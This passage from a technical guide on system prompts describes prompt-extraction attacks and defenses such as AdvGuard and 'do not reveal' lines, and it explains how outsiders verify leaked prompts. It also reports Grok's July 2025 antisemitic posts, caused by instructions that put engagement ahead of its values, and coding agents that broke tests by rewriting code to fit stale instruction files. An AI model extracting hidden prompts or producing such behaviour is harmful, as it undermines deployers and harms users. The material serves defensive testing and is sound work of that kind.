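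*Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (Nayan, Ji and colleagues, 2026) presents AdvGuard, a system that monitors the user's messages without access to the system prompt or the model's replies. A classifier scores each message on its own. AdvGuard also links each message to the most similar earlier one, so that repeated variations on one request form a growing cluster. Once a cluster reaches 30 messages, a statistical test checks whether it is unusual, and a small neural network decides whether to block the rest of the session.

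| Defense | Leakage without it | Leakage with it | Measured cost | Attacker in the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Do not reveal" line (Zheng and colleagues) | Similarity of 0.719 | 0.676 | None reported | Standardized extraction attempts |
| Long text on known attacks (Zheng and colleagues) | Similarity of 0.719 | 0.587 | None reported | Standardized extraction attempts |
| "Do not reveal" line (Jawad and Brunel) | 27–59% of attempts | 11–51% | None reported | A fixed list of 59 messages |
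| Shield (Jawad and Brunel) | 27–59% of attempts | 4–8% | Almost no change in ordinary answers | A fixed list of 59 messages |
| AdvGuard (Nayan and colleagues) | Exact copy in 73–95% of cases | 0–1% | 33 ms per message; 1.3–3.4% of honest chat messages flagged | Adapts to each reply, within one session |

The three studies measured leakage differently, so their scores aren't comparable. Two texts on the same subject are similar even if neither copies the other, so a similarity of 0.587 doesn't mean that 58.7% of the prompt leaked.

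The shield's results are averages over many attacks on three small GPT models. An average of 8% could mean that every attack extracted the same 8% of prompts, or that nearly every prompt was extracted by at least one attack. Someone who tries all 59 messages may therefore succeed far more than 8% of the time. Jawad and Brunel didn't test attacks that build up over a conversation, and they warn that a shield may not stop kinds of attack missing from the search. Their check on ordinary answers compares overall meaning, so it might miss a specific fault, such as an assistant that no longer shows the cancellation terms.

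AdvGuard faced a more capable attacker, who could learn from each reply or refusal and hide attempts among ordinary questions. But Nayan and colleagues assumed the attacker stayed in one session and didn't work with other accounts, and they excluded instructions that arrive through documents or tools. Exact match is also a lenient measure for a defense, because a copy with one wrong word doesn't count as a leak. In one test on Qwen 2.5, a looser measure of shared wording fell only from 0.94 to 0.52.

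False alarms may be the bigger problem for a real product. Attacks made up a tenth of the messages in the mixed-traffic tests, which is probably far more than a travel company would see. Suppose Fernway receives 10,000 messages a day and ten of them are extraction attempts. At the false-alarm rates measured on ordinary conversations, AdvGuard would flag roughly 130 to 340 legitimate messages a day, some from customers halfway through rebooking a flight, to catch at most ten attacks.

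Filters on the model's replies also miss some leaks. Jawad and Brunel tried one that blocks any reply sharing five consecutive words with the prompt. It stopped many direct copies but missed most leaks that were translated or reworded.

A platform that runs its own model can use stronger defenses, but they lower response quality. Yang, Zeng and colleagues tested two methods that replace the prompt's text with learned numbers. These nearly eliminated leakage on small models, but response quality fell to between 4.0 and 5.3 out of 10, compared with 6.0 to 7.6 for defenses that only added text. Their own method keeps the text and adds learned numbers that hold the model's attention on the secrecy line. It leaked slightly more but preserved most of the quality. These methods, like V-Steer, don't work on a closed model that accepts only text.

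### What to keep out of the prompt

No defense in these tests is reliable enough to protect a password. OWASP, an open community that publishes software security guidance, reached the same conclusion in its 2025 list of risks for language-model applications. Its entry *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage* advises developers not to treat the system prompt as a secret or a security control. It adds that attackers can work out many of the rules by using the product, without seeing the wording.

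The current edition of the OWASP LLM Top 10 (OWASP, 2026) came out in August. According to the security company Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), it replaces "System Prompt Leakage" with the broader "Hidden Context Exposure", in eighth place. The new category also covers tool descriptions, retrieved documents and anything else in the request that the user doesn't see. Developers should assume that "hidden context is discoverable". The training company SecureFlag's guide to the category, *Hidden Context Exposure Vulnerability in LLM*, rates an exposure from informational to critical, depending on what the text contains and whether the product's security relies on hiding it.

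Suppose Fernway's staff, over several busy months, had added these lines:

```
6. To look up hotel rates, use the key HTL-4471-XQ.
7. Anyone who gives a Fernway email address is staff and may see
   any customer's booking.
8. If a customer complains twice, offer a $100 credit. Do not
   offer it sooner.
9. In an emergency, call Marta Reis at home on 555-0142.
```

All four need to go, and a secrecy line wouldn't make any of them safe:

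- The software that calls the hotel service should hold the key and add it to each call, so that the model never receives it. Fernway should also replace the key, because old copies of the prompt may survive in logs.
- Line 7 is dangerous even if nobody extracts it, since anyone can type an email address. The login system should establish who the user is, and the booking tool should return only the records that this user may see.
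- Line 8 works only while it is secret. Once a customer posts it on a forum, everyone will complain twice. Fernway could have its software decide who qualifies from the booking record, or adopt a credit policy that it is happy for customers to know.
- The transfer tool can route emergencies to whoever is on duty, without putting anyone's home number in the prompt.

Prompt patches carry a further risk because they often describe the mistake they were meant to correct. A lawyer could use "Stop telling customers that the Hotel Miramar has a lifeguard" as evidence that the model had given customers false information. "Describe hotel facilities only from the current listing" corrects the same fault, reveals less, and also covers other hotels.

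OWASP also recommends controlling behavior outside the prompt where possible. Fernway still needs line 4, but a customer who read it would learn nothing harmful.

Once the system prompt contains no sensitive material, there is little reason to tell the model to keep it secret. That instruction may deter a casual request, but it gives the model one more rule to follow and could make it evasive when a customer reasonably asks why a refund isn't available.

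### What leaks have shown outsiders

Extraction also helps people find out why a product's behavior changed. For example, a leaked copy of GPT-4o's prompts let outsiders compare the wording before and after OpenAI's emergency edit.

Deployers can be among those outsiders, because a provider may put its own text ahead of theirs. In *54 posts tagged "system-prompts"*, Willison describes asking GPT-5 for the date through OpenAI's programming interface in August 2025. The model gave the correct date, even when Willison supplied a system prompt that only told it to speak French, so it must have received the date from text that OpenAI had added. Another developer, Tommy Hughes, extracted what appeared to be that text, which included a default level of detail of 3 out of 10. Willison could find no official documentation of it. A deployer trying to explain short replies would have wanted to know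 about that setting.

A company's published prompt may not settle the matter either. After xAI's chatbot Grok produced antisemitic posts in July 2025, Willison first suspected two passages in the prompt that xAI had published. xAI itself blamed different wording, including a line about not being afraid to offend "people who are politically correct". That line had never appeared in the published versions.

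### Checking an extracted prompt

A single extraction is weak evidence, because a model asked for its prompt produces probable text, which may be a typical system prompt rather than the real one. The model may also fill gaps with phrases from its training data. In tests by Zheng and colleagues, 11 of the 41 models named the wrong developer, most often OpenAI, and six of those never named the right one, however the researchers asked. Repeated extractions can therefore agree even when the text is wrong, because a model can give the same wrong answer each time.

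Several checks together make a stronger case:

1. Repeat the extraction in separate sessions. Within one conversation, the model can simply copy its earlier answer. Willison accepted the prompt for ChatGPT's study mode as probably real after several approaches produced the same text.
2. Rule out other sources. Text that seemed to be the prompt of Grok 4 Heavy may have come from a web search that found the prompt of the ordinary Grok 4.
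3. Compare the result with a copy that didn't come from the model. Zheng and colleagues' extraction from Grok 4.1 Fast had a similarity of 0.89 to xAI's published prompt. For one component of Claude Code, the similarity was 0.94 to text recovered from the installed software.
4. Test what the text predicts. If it sets a default length, replies should change when the user asks for a different one. This supports the extraction without proving the exact words.
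5. Try the same method on a product whose prompt is public. Zheng and colleagues scored 0.87 on Google's Gemini CLI but only 0.67 on OpenAI's Codex CLI, so success on one product doesn't guarantee an accurate copy of another.

A high similarity score can also hide an error in the line that matters. "Do not promise refunds" and "Do not refuse refunds" would probably score as close matches. Someone who wants to show that Fernway changed its refund rule should compare that line in dated extractions from before and after the supposed edit. If a line is missing from one extraction, the model may just have left it out. But if the line appears in all ten new sessions and in none of ten from the week before, an edit is the likely explanation, provided the model snapshot stayed the same.

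## Finding what the edit broke

A regression is a behavior that was acceptable before a change and is worse after it. Fernway's staff rewrote line 4 because of complaints about refunds, so most of their tests have been refund questions. Those tests wouldn't reveal that the assistant had got worse at something else, such as showing the cancellation terms before a booking. Customers might not complain about that for weeks, and by then the staff may have changed several other things.

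A regression can arise in at least five ways, and each tends to leave a different sign.

| Cause | What it might look like at Fernway | Sign |
|---|---|---|
| A rule applies too widely | The assistant transfers customers whose tickets are plainly refundable | The reply follows the new line to the letter and is still wrong |
| Two rules conflict | Some refund answers are complete, and others stop short to stay under 120 words | Identical requests get replies that obey one rule or the other |
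| A rule takes attention from others | The assistant shows the cancellation terms less often | Compliance falls on a rule unrelated to the edit, and recovers when staff remove the new text |
| Old text returns through another code path | The mobile app won't discuss refunds, but the website will | The change starts with a software release or affects one channel, and the prompt file is the same as before |
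| A new model reads the same prompt differently | Replies stop mentioning the support line | The change starts with a new model snapshot and includes behaviors that no line mentions |

If the assistant starts leaving out the cancellation terms after the edit, the cause could be a conflict or lost attention, and removing the new text would fix both. The staff can tell which it is by trying to write a reply that obeys every line. If they can't do it in 120 words, the lines conflict, and they have to decide which one takes priority. If they can, the cause is lost attention.

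### The length limits in Claude Code

In April 2026, Anthropic caused a regression in Claude Code by adding a line to its system prompt that looked harmless. The company was preparing the tool for Claude Opus 4.7, a model that tends to write at length, which makes it better at hard problems but uses more tokens. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, one remedy was this new line, which limited text between tool calls to 25 words and limited the final response to 100 words unless the task required more detail.

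Anthropic tested the line internally for several weeks, saw no regression in the evaluations it ran, and released the line alongside Opus 4.7 on April 16. The company was already investigating complaints about Claude Code that dated back to early March, and as part of that work it ran more ablations on the system prompt with a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic removed the line on April 20.

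Anthropic didn't specify whether the 3% drop is relative or in percentage points. If the model scored 50% before, its new score would be 48.5% if the drop is relative and 47% if it is in percentage points. The company also didn't name the evaluation or give its size, so outsiders can't judge how precise the figure is.

The post doesn't explain why shorter text would lead to worse code. Perhaps the model uses the text between tool calls to note what it has found and what it will do next. If so, the 25-word limit was too broad, since it applied to all such text however hard the task, and only the limit on final responses had an exception. But Anthropic also said the line did its damage in combination with other prompt changes, so an interaction between lines played some part.

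Two other faults caused the earlier complaints, and neither involved the prompt. Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning on March 4 and reversed the change on April 7. From March 26, a bug made Claude Code discard the model's earlier reasoning on every turn once a session had been idle for over an hour. Anthropic fixed the bug on April 10, so both faults were gone before the length limits went live. They still made the complaints hard to interpret, because three changes that affected different users at different times looked like one vague decline. They may also have led Anthropic to remove the bad line sooner, since it was already searching for faults when it released the line.

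After the reversal, a Reddit user reported that instructions to be brief were still in the prompt. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) treats this as confirmed, but the phrases the user quoted, such as "short and concise", don't come from the line Anthropic removed. The prompt may have contained other requests for brevity.

Overlapping lines of that kind are a problem for ablation. Let $S(P)$ be the score of prompt $P$ on some evaluation. Ablation measures the effect of line $i$ as

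$$\Delta_i = S(P) - S(P \text{ without } i)$$

Suppose two lines both ask for short replies, and the assistant scores 85% with both, 85% with either one alone and 90% with neither (invented figures). Removing either line alone doesn't change the score, but removing both raises it by five points. A thorough search would therefore also remove lines in pairs. Fernway's five lines form only ten pairs, but 80 lines form 80 × 79 ÷ 2 = 3,160. A deployer with a long prompt can limit the search to pairs that include the newest line and pairs of lines on the same subject.

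Anthropic promised to change how it handles edits to Claude Code's prompt:

- It will run a broad set of evaluations, separately for each model, on every change to the system prompt.
- It will continue the ablations to learn what each line does.
- It has built tools that make prompt changes easier to review and audit.
- It has added guidance to CLAUDE.md, a file of project instructions that Claude Code reads, to ensure that a change meant for one model applies only to that model. The length limits reached Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 as well as Opus 4.7.
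- Any change that might make the model less capable will get a trial period, more evaluations and a gradual release.

More Anthropic employees will also use the exact version of Claude Code that customers have, and the company will improve its code review tool. The broader evaluations address the failure most directly, because the evaluations used during several weeks of testing didn't detect the damage.

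### How prompts grow and contradict themselves

In real projects, developers add text to prompts far more often than they remove it. Tafreshipour, Almeida and colleagues (2024), in *Prompting in the Wild*, collected 1,262 prompt changes from 243 open-source Python projects, up to August 2024. Additions made up 30.1% of the individual edits and removals 8.8%. When developers edited a prompt's instructions and constraints, rather than its examples or background information, about half of the edits were additions.

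Developers rarely left a useful explanation of their prompt edits. Of 931 commit messages (the notes that accompany saved changes), only 204 mentioned the prompt, and most of those were as vague as "Update prompts". Someone tracing a regression through such a history would have to infer each line's purpose from its text.

Commercial prompts also change a lot between releases. Patsakis, Argyropoulos and Alepis (2026), in *Configuration, Not Conscience*, compared 12 successive prompts that Anthropic published for its Claude Sonnet models. On average, each release added or removed a total of 1,319 words but changed the prompt's length by only 362. A deployer that tracks only prompt length would miss most of this rewriting. Leaked copies of Claude prompts from a similar period showed more than ten times as much turnover, which Patsakis and colleagues attribute to unreliable leaks.

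Repeated fixes can still improve a system overall. *Sports Agent* (2026) describes a data question-answering system that revises its own prompt configuration and accompanying instruction files after failures. Over 30 versions, its score on a fixed test set rose from 78.2 to 89.0. The score peaked at 89.5 with version 19, and none of the last eleven updates improved on that. It also fell between some versions. Some of these drops may be chance, but the paper warns that a fix for one kind of failure can harm other tasks.

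An added line may conflict with any line already in the prompt. Tafreshipour and colleagues used a model to look for edits that introduced an inconsistency. It flagged 205, and two researchers confirmed 15 of them. In one, a developer changed the chunk size in an instruction for writing code from 400 lines to 150, but the prompt still ended with a request for the next 400 lines. Another prompt contained a request for chapters that were "not short" and, later, the instruction "Keep it short!"

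Conflicts are more common in the instruction files that developers write for coding agents, which the agent's software adds to the prompt. dos Santos, Costa and colleagues (2026), in *Configuration Smells in AGENTS.md Files*, examined such files from 100 popular projects. A model flagged 28 files for conflicting instructions, and a researcher who read them confirmed 16, so a deployer that uses a model to look for conflicts should expect many false alarms. One of the 16 gave two different folders for new components. Thirteen of the 16 had at least 200 lines, compared with 42 of all 100 files.

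Providers' own prompts have the same problem. In *Arbiter*, Mason (2026) divided an early 2026 version of Claude Code's prompt into 56 blocks and compared them. Four of the 21 problems Mason found were direct contradictions about a to-do list tool. The general instructions were to "ALWAYS use" the tool, but the instructions for saving and submitting code were to "NEVER" use it. In Gemini CLI, Google's coding tool, one rule required a sentence of explanation before every tool call, and another limited output to fewer than three lines. The model can follow both rules in a task with one tool call, but probably not in a task with ten.

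Mason also had several models read the prompts of three coding tools and report anything notable. They produced 152 findings for 27 cents. In October 2026, Mason corrected the paper to say that nobody had recorded a human check of each finding, so the total is weak evidence of how many real faults there are. The to-do list contradictions come from the separate, hand-labelled analysis.

Patsakis and colleagues got an even higher number with a simple keyword search. They found language asking for both brevity and thoroughness in 286 of 407 system prompts, most of them leaked or reconstructed. They warn that this doesn't prove a contradiction, since a prompt can reasonably ask for short answers to simple questions and thorough answers to hard ones.

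All of these studies analyzed text, so they show that contradictory instructions are common but not how often a contradiction changes what a user gets. When two rules conflict, the model follows one without reporting an error, and may follow the other next time. To find out whether a conflict matters, a deployer has to send the same request repeatedly and count how often the model follows each rule.

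Few projects are set up to find what an edit broke. Tafreshipour and colleagues tried to rerun prompts from 101 projects with documented changes, and only seven had suitable test cases or example inputs. The edit had the intended effect in four of the seven. In two, the replies didn't change, and in one the model added content nobody had asked for. Seven projects are too few to estimate how often edits fail.

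Rules can also interfere without contradicting each other, as Yang and colleagues found when they stated 19 requirements together. One remedy is to include a rule only when it's relevant. Anthropic moved Claude Code's detailed instructions for reviewing and verifying code out of the system prompt and into separate files, which the model opens when it needs them. Fernway's software could similarly add the booking rules only after a customer has chosen a trip. But if the software fails to detect that choice, the rules will be missing when the model needs them.

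### Old instructions that return

Software often assembles a system prompt from several pieces, so someone who corrects an instruction in one piece may miss copies of it in the others. Mason found 13 overlaps in Claude Code's prompt where the same constraint appeared in two or three places with slightly different wording.

xAI shut Grok down on the social network X after the chatbot made antisemitic posts in July 2025, some of them praising Hitler. In a statement quoted at length in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), xAI blamed deprecated instructions. It said an update to code upstream of the bot had added them to the model's input at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7. The underlying model hadn't changed, and the instructions stayed live for 16 hours.

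xAI noticed the bad replies on the morning of July 8 and used ablations to find out which instructions were responsible. According to a copy of the full statement, xAI (2025) listed eleven restored instructions, including harmless ones such as replying in the language of the post. It blamed three lines:

- One told Grok that it was not afraid to offend people who are politically correct.
- One told it to understand the tone, context and language of a post and reflect them in its response.
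- One told it to reply "just like a human", keep the reply engaging and avoid repeating what the post had already said.

Of the three lines, only the one about giving offense looks dangerous on its own. The other two are ordinary style advice that a deployer might give a friendly shopping assistant. But Grok was replying in public threads, some of which contained hate speech, and reflecting the tone of a hateful post meant writing a hateful reply. xAI said these lines led Grok to put engaging the user, or agreeing with earlier posts in the thread, ahead of its core values.

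xAI also said that it tests the bot's system prompt before release, against the range of people who use X. It didn't explain why those tests failed to stop the upstream update. A test of the approved prompt can't detect text that other code adds later, so the test has to cover the complete request as the model receives it. After the incident, xAI deleted the added instructions and reran simulations of the threads that had triggered the bad replies. It also said that it had added monitoring and new checks before release.

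Ha (2025), in *xAI apologizes for Grok's extremist & antisemitic posts*, quotes the historian Angus Johnston, who called xAI's explanations "easily falsified". NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) pointed to a different edit. Over the weekend, xAI had added a line to Grok's published prompt telling it not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims if they were well substantiated, and it removed the line on Tuesday, July 8.

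Some evidence suggests that the weekend edit affected Grok's answers. According to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*, reporters asked Grok 41 political questions under prompts xAI had used at different times. On one question about political violence, Grok declined to take a side under the May prompt but gave an answer under the July 6 prompt. The test concerned political opinions, so it doesn't show that the edit caused the antisemitic posts.

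Both edits may have contributed. The later one fits the timing of the worst posts better, since they peaked on July 8. But xAI removed the published line on the same day it shut the bot down, so Grok's better behavior afterward can't show which removal helped. To separate the effects of the two edits, xAI would have had to replay the same threads with each edit alone, with both and with neither. The statement mentions "multiple ablations and experiments" but gives no failure rates, and outsiders couldn't see the restored instructions until xAI published them.

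Old text can also cause problems if it stays the same while what it describes changes. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026) tested coding agents on projects whose instruction files no longer matched the code. In 20 of 80 runs, OpenAI's Codex CLI rewrote existing code to fit the outdated file. After the researchers restored the projects' original tests, those tests failed in 17 of the 20 runs. Claude Code never rewrote existing code this way, but the new code it wrote rarely matched the existing code.

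Adding one sentence to the instructions stopped Codex CLI's rewrites. Across both agents, the share of choices that matched the existing code rose by 87 percentage points to 91.4%. The equivalent problem at Fernway would be a prompt that still describes last year's cancellation policy. Line 4 avoids this by sending the assistant to the current fare rules.

Instructions can also be lost before they reach the model. Mason reports that when Gemini CLI summarized a long conversation to save space, the summary format had no place for preferences the user had asked it to remember. A deployer can catch text that reappears or goes missing by logging the full request, or at least a fingerprint of its fixed parts, and comparing it with the approved version. The comparison should cover every channel, because a website and a mobile app may assemble their prompts differently.

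### A new model under the same prompt

Changing the model can cause a regression even when the prompt stays the same. Yang and colleagues measured this with three 2024 versions of GPT-4o and three versions of Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters. For each possible update within a family, they compared how often replies met each requirement before and after, both when the prompt stated the requirement and when it didn't.

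Most requirements held steady or improved, but compliance fell in 22.9% of cases. It fell by more than 20% for 5.9% of unstated requirements, almost twice the rate for stated ones. If Fernway relies on 40 behaviors that its prompt never mentions, it could expect an update to reduce compliance this much for two or three of them.

A minor update to GPT-4o, from the May 2024 version to the August 2024 version, made the model 48% less likely to write skimmable text and 14% less likely to mention customer support. Rereading the prompt would not reveal these losses, because it doesn't state either requirement. Yang and colleagues recommend testing all the requirements after each update, including the unstated ones, and then deciding again which of them the prompt needs to state.

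These models are old, and newer ones may have steadier defaults. But Anthropic still adjusts Claude Code before each model release because, it says, each model behaves slightly differently. The length limits began as one of those adjustments.

A new model can also make old patches unnecessary. *Claude Code 2.0 System Prompt Changes* (2025) compares Claude Code's prompt before and after Anthropic moved the tool to Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic removed 26 lines and added seven, cutting the prompt from 188 lines to 169. Some of the deleted lines looked like quick fixes for faults that the new model no longer had, though this is an outsider's reading.

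Deployers can do the same. The cloud company Upsun removed about 80% of its code review agent's prompt, along with the agent's four sub-agents, after reading about Anthropic's similar cut to Claude Code. Upsun's *Prompts are the new legacy code* reports that quality on Claude Opus 5 didn't change, the cost of a review fell by more than half and reviews finished about 25% faster. Upsun changed the prompt and the sub-agents together, so these figures don't show how much the shorter prompt contributed.

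When Fernway moves to a new snapshot, its staff should first run the existing prompt, unedited, on both the old and new snapshots. They can then fix what the update broke and try deleting lines that the new model may not need. If they switch models and rewrite the prompt on the same day, and customers stop seeing the cancellation terms, they won't know which change to undo.

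## Designing a regression test for prompt edits

A regression test for a prompt edit runs the same requests under the old and new prompts and checks whether anything got worse. In ordinary software, a single failed test usually points to a fault, but a language model's replies vary from run to run. The test therefore has to compare how often replies fail each requirement under the two prompts, and check whether any difference is larger than chance would likely produce.

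Ma, Yang and Kästner (2023) made an early case for such tests in *(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?* They had five versions of GPT-3.5 label online comments as toxic or not, using the same four prompts for each version. Accuracy fell in 58.8% of the combinations of prompt and model update, and 10.9% of answers went from right to wrong. Even when an update raised accuracy, at least one right answer turned wrong 87.9% of the time, so a test that allowed no new errors would block most updates. Average accuracy, however, can hide losses concentrated in one group. Among the GitHub discussions in one dataset, 42.5% were toxic, but these accounted for 90% of the new errors. Ma and colleagues therefore recommend scoring groups of similar cases and limiting how far each group's score may fall.

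The same approach suits prompt edits. The full procedure has eight steps:

1. List the requirements, including those the prompt doesn't state.
2. Collect cases that could show a failure of each one.
3. Choose a validator for each requirement and measure its errors.
4. Fix the model snapshot, the settings and the rest of the request.
5. Run both prompts on the same cases, several times each.
6. Compare the results group by group.
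7. Remove the new lines one at a time and run the cases again.
8. Accept the edit, reject it or extend the test, by a rule written before step 5.

### Requirements and cases

Fernway's prompt states the obvious requirements. Line 3 alone contains three: show the total price, show the cancellation terms, and wait for agreement. To find the unstated ones, the staff can read replies they were happy with and note anything whose absence would have annoyed a customer. They might add requirements to answer in the customer's language and give the right support number.

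*PromptPex* (Sharma, de Halleux and colleagues, 2025) automates part of this work. The tool uses a model to extract checkable rules from a prompt, write the opposite of each rule, and invent inputs for both. The opposites yield inputs that push a model toward breaking the original rule. Across 22 prompts and four open-weight models, these tests exposed more violations than tests written by a model given detailed general instructions for writing good tests. On average, 89% of the extracted rules were in the prompt. Sharma and colleagues attribute the rest to gaps in the prompts, such as not specifying whether a news classifier may assign two categories, so these extra rules may be requirements the prompt's author forgot. The tool doesn't handle multi-turn conversations, so Fernway would have to write its own cases for customers who argue.

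The cases should come from four places:

- Real conversations, chosen at random and stripped of personal data. Only these can show how often customers meet a failure.
- Past failures, including the nine requests that still produced false refund promises after Fernway repaired its search.
- Conflicts, in which a customer pushes back or innocently asks for something a line forbids.
- Safe requests that resemble unsafe ones. For Fernway, these are customers with refundable tickets who ask in the same words as customers without them.

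It's easy to neglect the safe requests, and a single average can hide the errors a prompt edit causes. In one of the sets that Ma and colleagues used, only 41 of 1,000 comments were toxic. A model that called every comment harmless would have scored 95.9%, higher than any combination they tested. An assistant that denied all refunds would also score well on a test with few refundable tickets, so Fernway should report results for refundable and non-refundable tickets separately.

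Even when nobody can say what the ideal reply is, it may be clear that two replies should agree. For example, a customer who asks politely about a ticket and one who asks rudely should get the same decision. Checking such pairs is called metamorphic testing. A survey of the technique, *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026), warns that two replies can also disagree by chance, and that many studies ran each case only once or a few times.

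Staff who see a case fail will reword the prompt until it passes. After that, passing the case is only weak evidence of how the prompt handles requests they haven't seen. Fernway should therefore set aside perhaps a third of its cases and use them only for the final comparison.

*Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software* (Zhou, 2026) proposes a frozen suite for software in regulated fields such as clinical research. The suite is a small set of cases that covers the main uses and earlier failures. The team reruns it whenever it changes the model version, the prompt templates, the search ranking or a large part of the document store. Freezing the suite makes results comparable over time, but the cases may become less representative as customers' questions change. A reasonable compromise is to keep the old cases and report results on new ones separately. Zhou's proposal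 draws on experience with one product and is the least tested idea in this section.

### Validators and their errors

A script can count words or confirm that the assistant called search_trips before it quoted a price. Most other requirements need a person or a second model to check them because, as *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) points out, two replies can mean the same thing in different words. That person or model also needs all the information the judgment depends on. The validator in PromptPex receives the prompt and the reply but not the user's input, and it checks whether the reply complies with the prompt, not whether it is correct. It could detect that a refund answer ran over 120 words but not that the answer was false.

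Two people can measure a validator's error by labeling a few hundred replies, half from each prompt, without knowing which prompt produced a reply or what the validator decided. If they often disagree with each other, the requirement needs clearer wording. Comparing the validator's decisions with their agreed labels gives $s$, the share of bad replies that the validator flags, and $f$, the share of good replies that it flags.

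Overall agreement with the human labels is a poor substitute for these rates. If nine replies in 1,000 contain a false promise, a validator that passes every reply agrees with the humans 99.1% of the time. A random sample of 200 replies would contain only about two false promises, so the staff should add known bad replies from old logs to estimate $s$.

If the true failure rate is $r$, the validator reports a rate of

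$$q = s\,r + f\,(1-r)$$

When $s$ and $f$ are the same under both prompts, the reported change is

$$q_{\text{new}} - q_{\text{old}} = (s-f)\,(r_{\text{new}} - r_{\text{old}})$$

If a validator has $s = 0.90$ and $f = 0.05$, a rise in the true failure rate from 20% to 23% raises the reported rate from 22.0% to 24.55%. The reported difference is 2.55 percentage points instead of 3, so the test needs more cases to detect it.

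When failures are rare, false flags far outnumber real ones. If nine in every 1,000 replies contained a false promise, the same validator would flag about 58 replies, and only eight of those would contain one. A person has to read the flagged replies before anyone draws a conclusion from them.

Errors that differ between the two prompts are worse, because they can make equal failure rates look different. Fernway's new line 4 makes the assistant say more often that it can't confirm a refund. Suppose the validator mistakes some of these correct replies for failures, so that $f$ is 5% under the old prompt and 9% under the new one. With a true failure rate of 20% under both, the reported rate would rise from 22.0% to 25.2%. The staff might then reject a harmless edit, so the labelled sample needs replies from both prompts.

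If the rates are known for each prompt, the staff can correct the result with $r = (q-f)/(s-f)$. The accuracy of this correction is limited by the labels used to estimate the rates. For example, when $s$ is 90%, an estimate from 50 bad replies has a standard error of about 4 points.

### Keeping everything else the same

A comparison shows the effect of an edit only if nothing else changes. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* recommends recording the model version, the API and sampling settings, the prompt template, the document store, the state of the tools, and the computing environment.

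Fernway's test should name a dated model snapshot and give both prompts the same saved fare rules and search results. The request should also contain a fixed date, or "Friday" in a test case will refer to a different date next week. Tools should act on a test copy of the booking system, which the software resets after each run. The test should alternate the old and new prompts during the same hours so that any change on the provider's side affects both.

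A validator that is itself a model needs the same care. Sharma and colleagues generated tests with a GPT-5 snapshot and judged the replies with o4-mini. OpenAI scheduled both snapshots to shut down on its own service before the end of 2026. A deployer who replaces a validator has to measure the new one's error rates and rescore the old replies, or a change of judge could look like a change in the product.

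Before relying on the suite, the staff should break the prompt on purpose. If they delete line 3 and every test still passes, the suite isn't testing line 3. This practice is called mutation testing, and *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) builds it into a toolkit for testing agents.

### How many cases to run

Suppose 80% of replies meet a requirement under the old prompt and 77% under the new one. A test could easily miss a loss of this size, as Anthropic's first tests missed the one caused by Claude Code's length limits. Tests are usually designed to have a 5% chance of a false alarm if the edit changed nothing (the significance level) and an 80% chance of detecting the loss if it is real (the power).

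If each prompt answers its own random set of cases, the number of cases needed per prompt is

$$n \approx 7.85 \times \frac{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_1-p_2)^2} = 7.85 \times \frac{0.3371}{0.0009} \approx 2{,}900$$

The 7.85 is $(1.96 + 0.84)^2$, where 1.96 comes from the significance level and 0.84 from the power.

If both prompts answer the same cases, only the cases whose outcome changes matter. Let $b$ be the share that pass under the old prompt and fail under the new one, and $c$ the share that do the opposite. With $b = 6\%$ and $c = 3\%$,

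$$n \approx 7.85 \times \frac{(b+c) - (b-c)^2}{(b-c)^2} = 7.85 \times \frac{0.0891}{0.0009} \approx 780$$

Using the same cases helps because some requests are hard under any prompt, and their difficulty cancels out in the comparison. How much it helps depends on how many outcomes change between prompts. If a case's results under the two prompts were independent, 33.8% of cases would change outcome, and the second formula would give 2,900, the same as the first. The staff can roughly estimate the number of changes in advance by running the old prompt twice on the same cases and counting how many outcomes change through randomness alone.

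The comparison itself takes a few seconds by hand. Of 780 cases, suppose 47 got worse and 23 got better. Divide the difference by the square root of the sum:

$$\frac{47-23}{\sqrt{47+23}} \approx 2.9$$

A value above 1.96 is significant at the 5% level, so this fall is unlikely to be due to chance. The calculation doesn't use the 710 cases that didn't change.

### Repeated runs and new cases

Running 100 cases ten times produces 1,000 replies, but it isn't as informative as running 1,000 cases once. Repeats show how consistently the model handles those 100 requests, while new cases also show how it handles other requests. For $n$ cases with $m$ runs each, the squared standard error of the pass rate is

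$$\text{SE}^2 = \frac{V_{\text{between}}}{n} + \frac{V_{\text{within}}}{n\,m}$$

where $V_{\text{between}}$ measures how much the chance of passing varies from case to case, and $V_{\text{within}}$ measures the randomness between runs of the same case. At a pass rate of 80%, the two add up to 0.16. Suppose they are 0.12 and 0.04. Then 1,000 cases run once give a standard error of 1.3 points, while 100 cases run ten times give 3.5 points. Those 1,000 repeated replies are worth about 130 separate cases. A team that counted them as 1,000 would be far too sure of its result.

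Repeats are more valuable for comparing two prompts, because differences in difficulty between cases cancel out. A $V_{\text{within}}$ of 0.04 means that 8% of cases would change outcome between two runs of the same prompt. In the example where 9% of cases changed outcome, nearly all of the changes would therefore be random, and repeats would average them out. With five runs per case, about 220 cases would have the same power as 780 cases run once, though replies per prompt would rise from 780 to 1,100. This is often worthwhile because writing a case usually costs more than generating a reply, but 220 cases cover fewer kinds of request.

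When each case is run several times, the staff should first subtract each case's pass rate under the old prompt from its pass rate under the new one. The result is the average of these differences. Its standard error is the standard deviation of the differences divided by the square root of the number of cases, not the number of replies.

### Rare failures and long lists

A test with no failures doesn't show that failures never happen. If the true failure rate is $r$, the chance of $n$ clean independent runs is $(1-r)^n$. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest rate that the result leaves plausible:

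$$r = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

For 300 runs, this is 0.99%. Fernway's problem is nine false promises in 1,000 conversations, or 0.9%, so 300 clean conversations under the new prompt wouldn't show that the edit had any effect. The old prompt would also produce 300 clean conversations about 7% of the time. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in 1,000, Fernway would need about 3,000 different conversations, all of them clean.

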